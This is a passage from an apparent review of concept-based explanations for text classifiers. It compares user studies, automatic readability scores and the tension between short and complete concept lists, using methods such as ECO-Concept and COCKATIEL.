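In one test of ECO-Concept, the text bottleneck that learns its concepts without human labels, Sun and colleagues showed participants four highlighted examples and asked them to find the one that didn't belong to the same concept as the others. They recruited 42 people for this test and a set of ratings. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy with ECO-Concept ranged from 70% to 90% across seven datasets, compared with 63% to 85% for COCKATIEL, the best of the other methods overall.

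ECO-Concept came first on every dataset, but sometimes by a small margin. Each method had 20 concepts per dataset, and three people answered each question, so each method received 60 answers per dataset. ECO-Concept led COCKATIEL by one answer on each of the Twitter and SciCite datasets, and by eight on the news articles.

A separate group of 24 people took part in a prediction test with 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. They first classified the texts themselves, then saw an explanation, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence. ProtoTEx, one of the methods compared, explains an output through typical training examples.

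| Explanation | Beer: correct | Beer: confidence | News: correct | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

These gains are much larger than those in Hase and Bansal's experiment with film reviews, but the task here was easier. Participants predicted the model's output for a text while looking at the explanation for that same text, which showed how much each concept contributed to each class. They could choose the class with the most support. The test shows that people could read the explanations, but not that they had learned how the model would treat a new text, which is what Hase and Bansal tried to measure.

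People's confidence ratings also didn't match their results. On beer reviews, every kind of explanation made people more accurate and less confident. With COCKATIEL, accuracy rose by 16 points while confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.13. Sun and colleagues suggest that confusing explanations reduce trust, which may be true, although these explanations also improved accuracy.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues ran a smaller study of the adjectives in their model for hate speech and counter-speech. Fifteen of their coworkers each looked at eight replies to hateful posts. For each reply, they saw the class the model predicted and the five adjectives that contributed most to that prediction, and rated each adjective as relevant, maybe relevant or irrelevant.

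Of the 600 ratings, 42% were "relevant", 30% "maybe relevant" and 28% "irrelevant". The share of "relevant" ratings was 62% for replies that gave facts, 51% for denunciations, 30% for humour and 25% for questions.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are generally meaningful to users. The study gives only modest support for this, because it included no other explanations for comparison and participants didn't have to predict or decide anything. A low rating also doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is at fault, because the model may really have used an irrelevant adjective.

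### Scoring readability without people

People can feasibly judge 20 concepts, but a sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) therefore proposes estimating readability automatically. The method collects the pieces of text that activate a concept most strongly and measures how similar they are in meaning. If they are similar enough to form one topic, a person should be able to understand the concept. The calculation gives the same result every time and can cover far more text than a person could read, so developers could use it to filter out unreadable concepts.

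The simplest version of this idea averages the similarity of all pairs. In an invented example, the strongest texts for one concept are "waiter", "waiters" and "waitress", with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.87. The strongest texts for another concept are "ignored us", "rolled his eyes" and "never came back", with similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.40. The second concept is bad service, and it would explain a negative review much better than a mention of a waiter would. A measure based on similarity could therefore favour concepts tied to particular words over those that people express in many ways, even though the latter are the main reason for using concepts with text.

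Sun and colleagues used a related measure, which scores how well the ten words that most activate a concept fit together as a topic. Their results allow a rough check against human judgment. In six of the seven datasets, this score ranked the four methods in the same order as the odd-one-out test, apart from ties. On hotel reviews, the top two methods swapped places.

This is encouraging for comparing methods on the same data, but comparing scores across datasets would be a mistake. COCKATIEL's concepts scored 0.41 on film reviews, where people found 83% of the odd examples, while ECO-Concept's scored 0.52 on SciCite, where people found only 70%. The figures are also averages over 20 concepts, so a measure that ranks methods correctly might still fail to identify which individual concepts are unreadable.

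### A short list or a complete one

People's preference for a few familiar concepts conflicts with faithfulness if a model uses many concepts, including some that have no name. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the example of an explanation for "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts. The bed has by far the largest weight, but a coffee table also counts against a bedroom and a visible patch of sky counts in favour of one. An explanation that mentions only the bed is easy to understand but leaves out the other 36 concepts. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues trained their model with random sets of adjectives, its test results improved as the sets grew, up to about 100 adjectives, which is three times the limit Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for images.

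Familiar concepts can also give the wrong impression of how a model works. In the experiments by Ramaswamy and colleagues, toilets, showers and bathtubs were all harder for a classifier to recognise than bathrooms. This casts doubt on the explanation that the model identified a bathroom by first detecting a toilet. The list of concepts also depended on which labelled pictures the researchers used. For the same model, the main concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection of pictures, but were a plaything and a road with another.

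One solution is to build models that rely on fewer concepts. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a penalty for shared adjectives, their model relied on fewer adjectives, and its average score was only about 0.01 lower. ECO-Concept's accuracy barely changed between 10 and 50 concepts, and with more than 20, a smaller share of the concepts had a clear meaning. So the conflict may be mild for simple classification tasks. But this approach doesn't help with a large language model that already exists.

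Another option is to show only the most important concepts for each decision, along with how much they leave out. If the contributions of all concepts add up to 4.0, ignoring plus and minus signs, and the five shown account for 3.0, the reader could see that a quarter is missing. But that quarter might contain what the reader needs to know. Even a list that covers most of the total is too short if a review stays blocked after its author has removed everything on the list.

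Developers could also combine many narrow features under one familiar name, such as "complaints about service". This keeps the list short without ignoring the smaller features, but it can hide important differences. If one feature responds to mentions of a waiter's foreign accent, the group's name would hide possible discrimination.

The right length also depends on the reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers looking for faults may accept more complicated explanations if they are more accurate. A moderator who works with the same filter every day could also learn some unfamiliar concepts from examples, as doctors learn to recognise patterns that patients have no words for. Someone whose review the filter has blocked once has little reason to learn them.

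Finally, software could read the full account instead of a person. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues see promise in having a second model decide which cases the first can handle and refer the rest to people. They suggest giving explanations to this second model, which could process hundreds of concept scores without getting tired. This would work only if the second model can detect a difference between explanations of wrong answers and those of right ones. The contract experiments give some reason to doubt that it can, since the explanations often pointed to the right evidence even when the answer was probably wrong.
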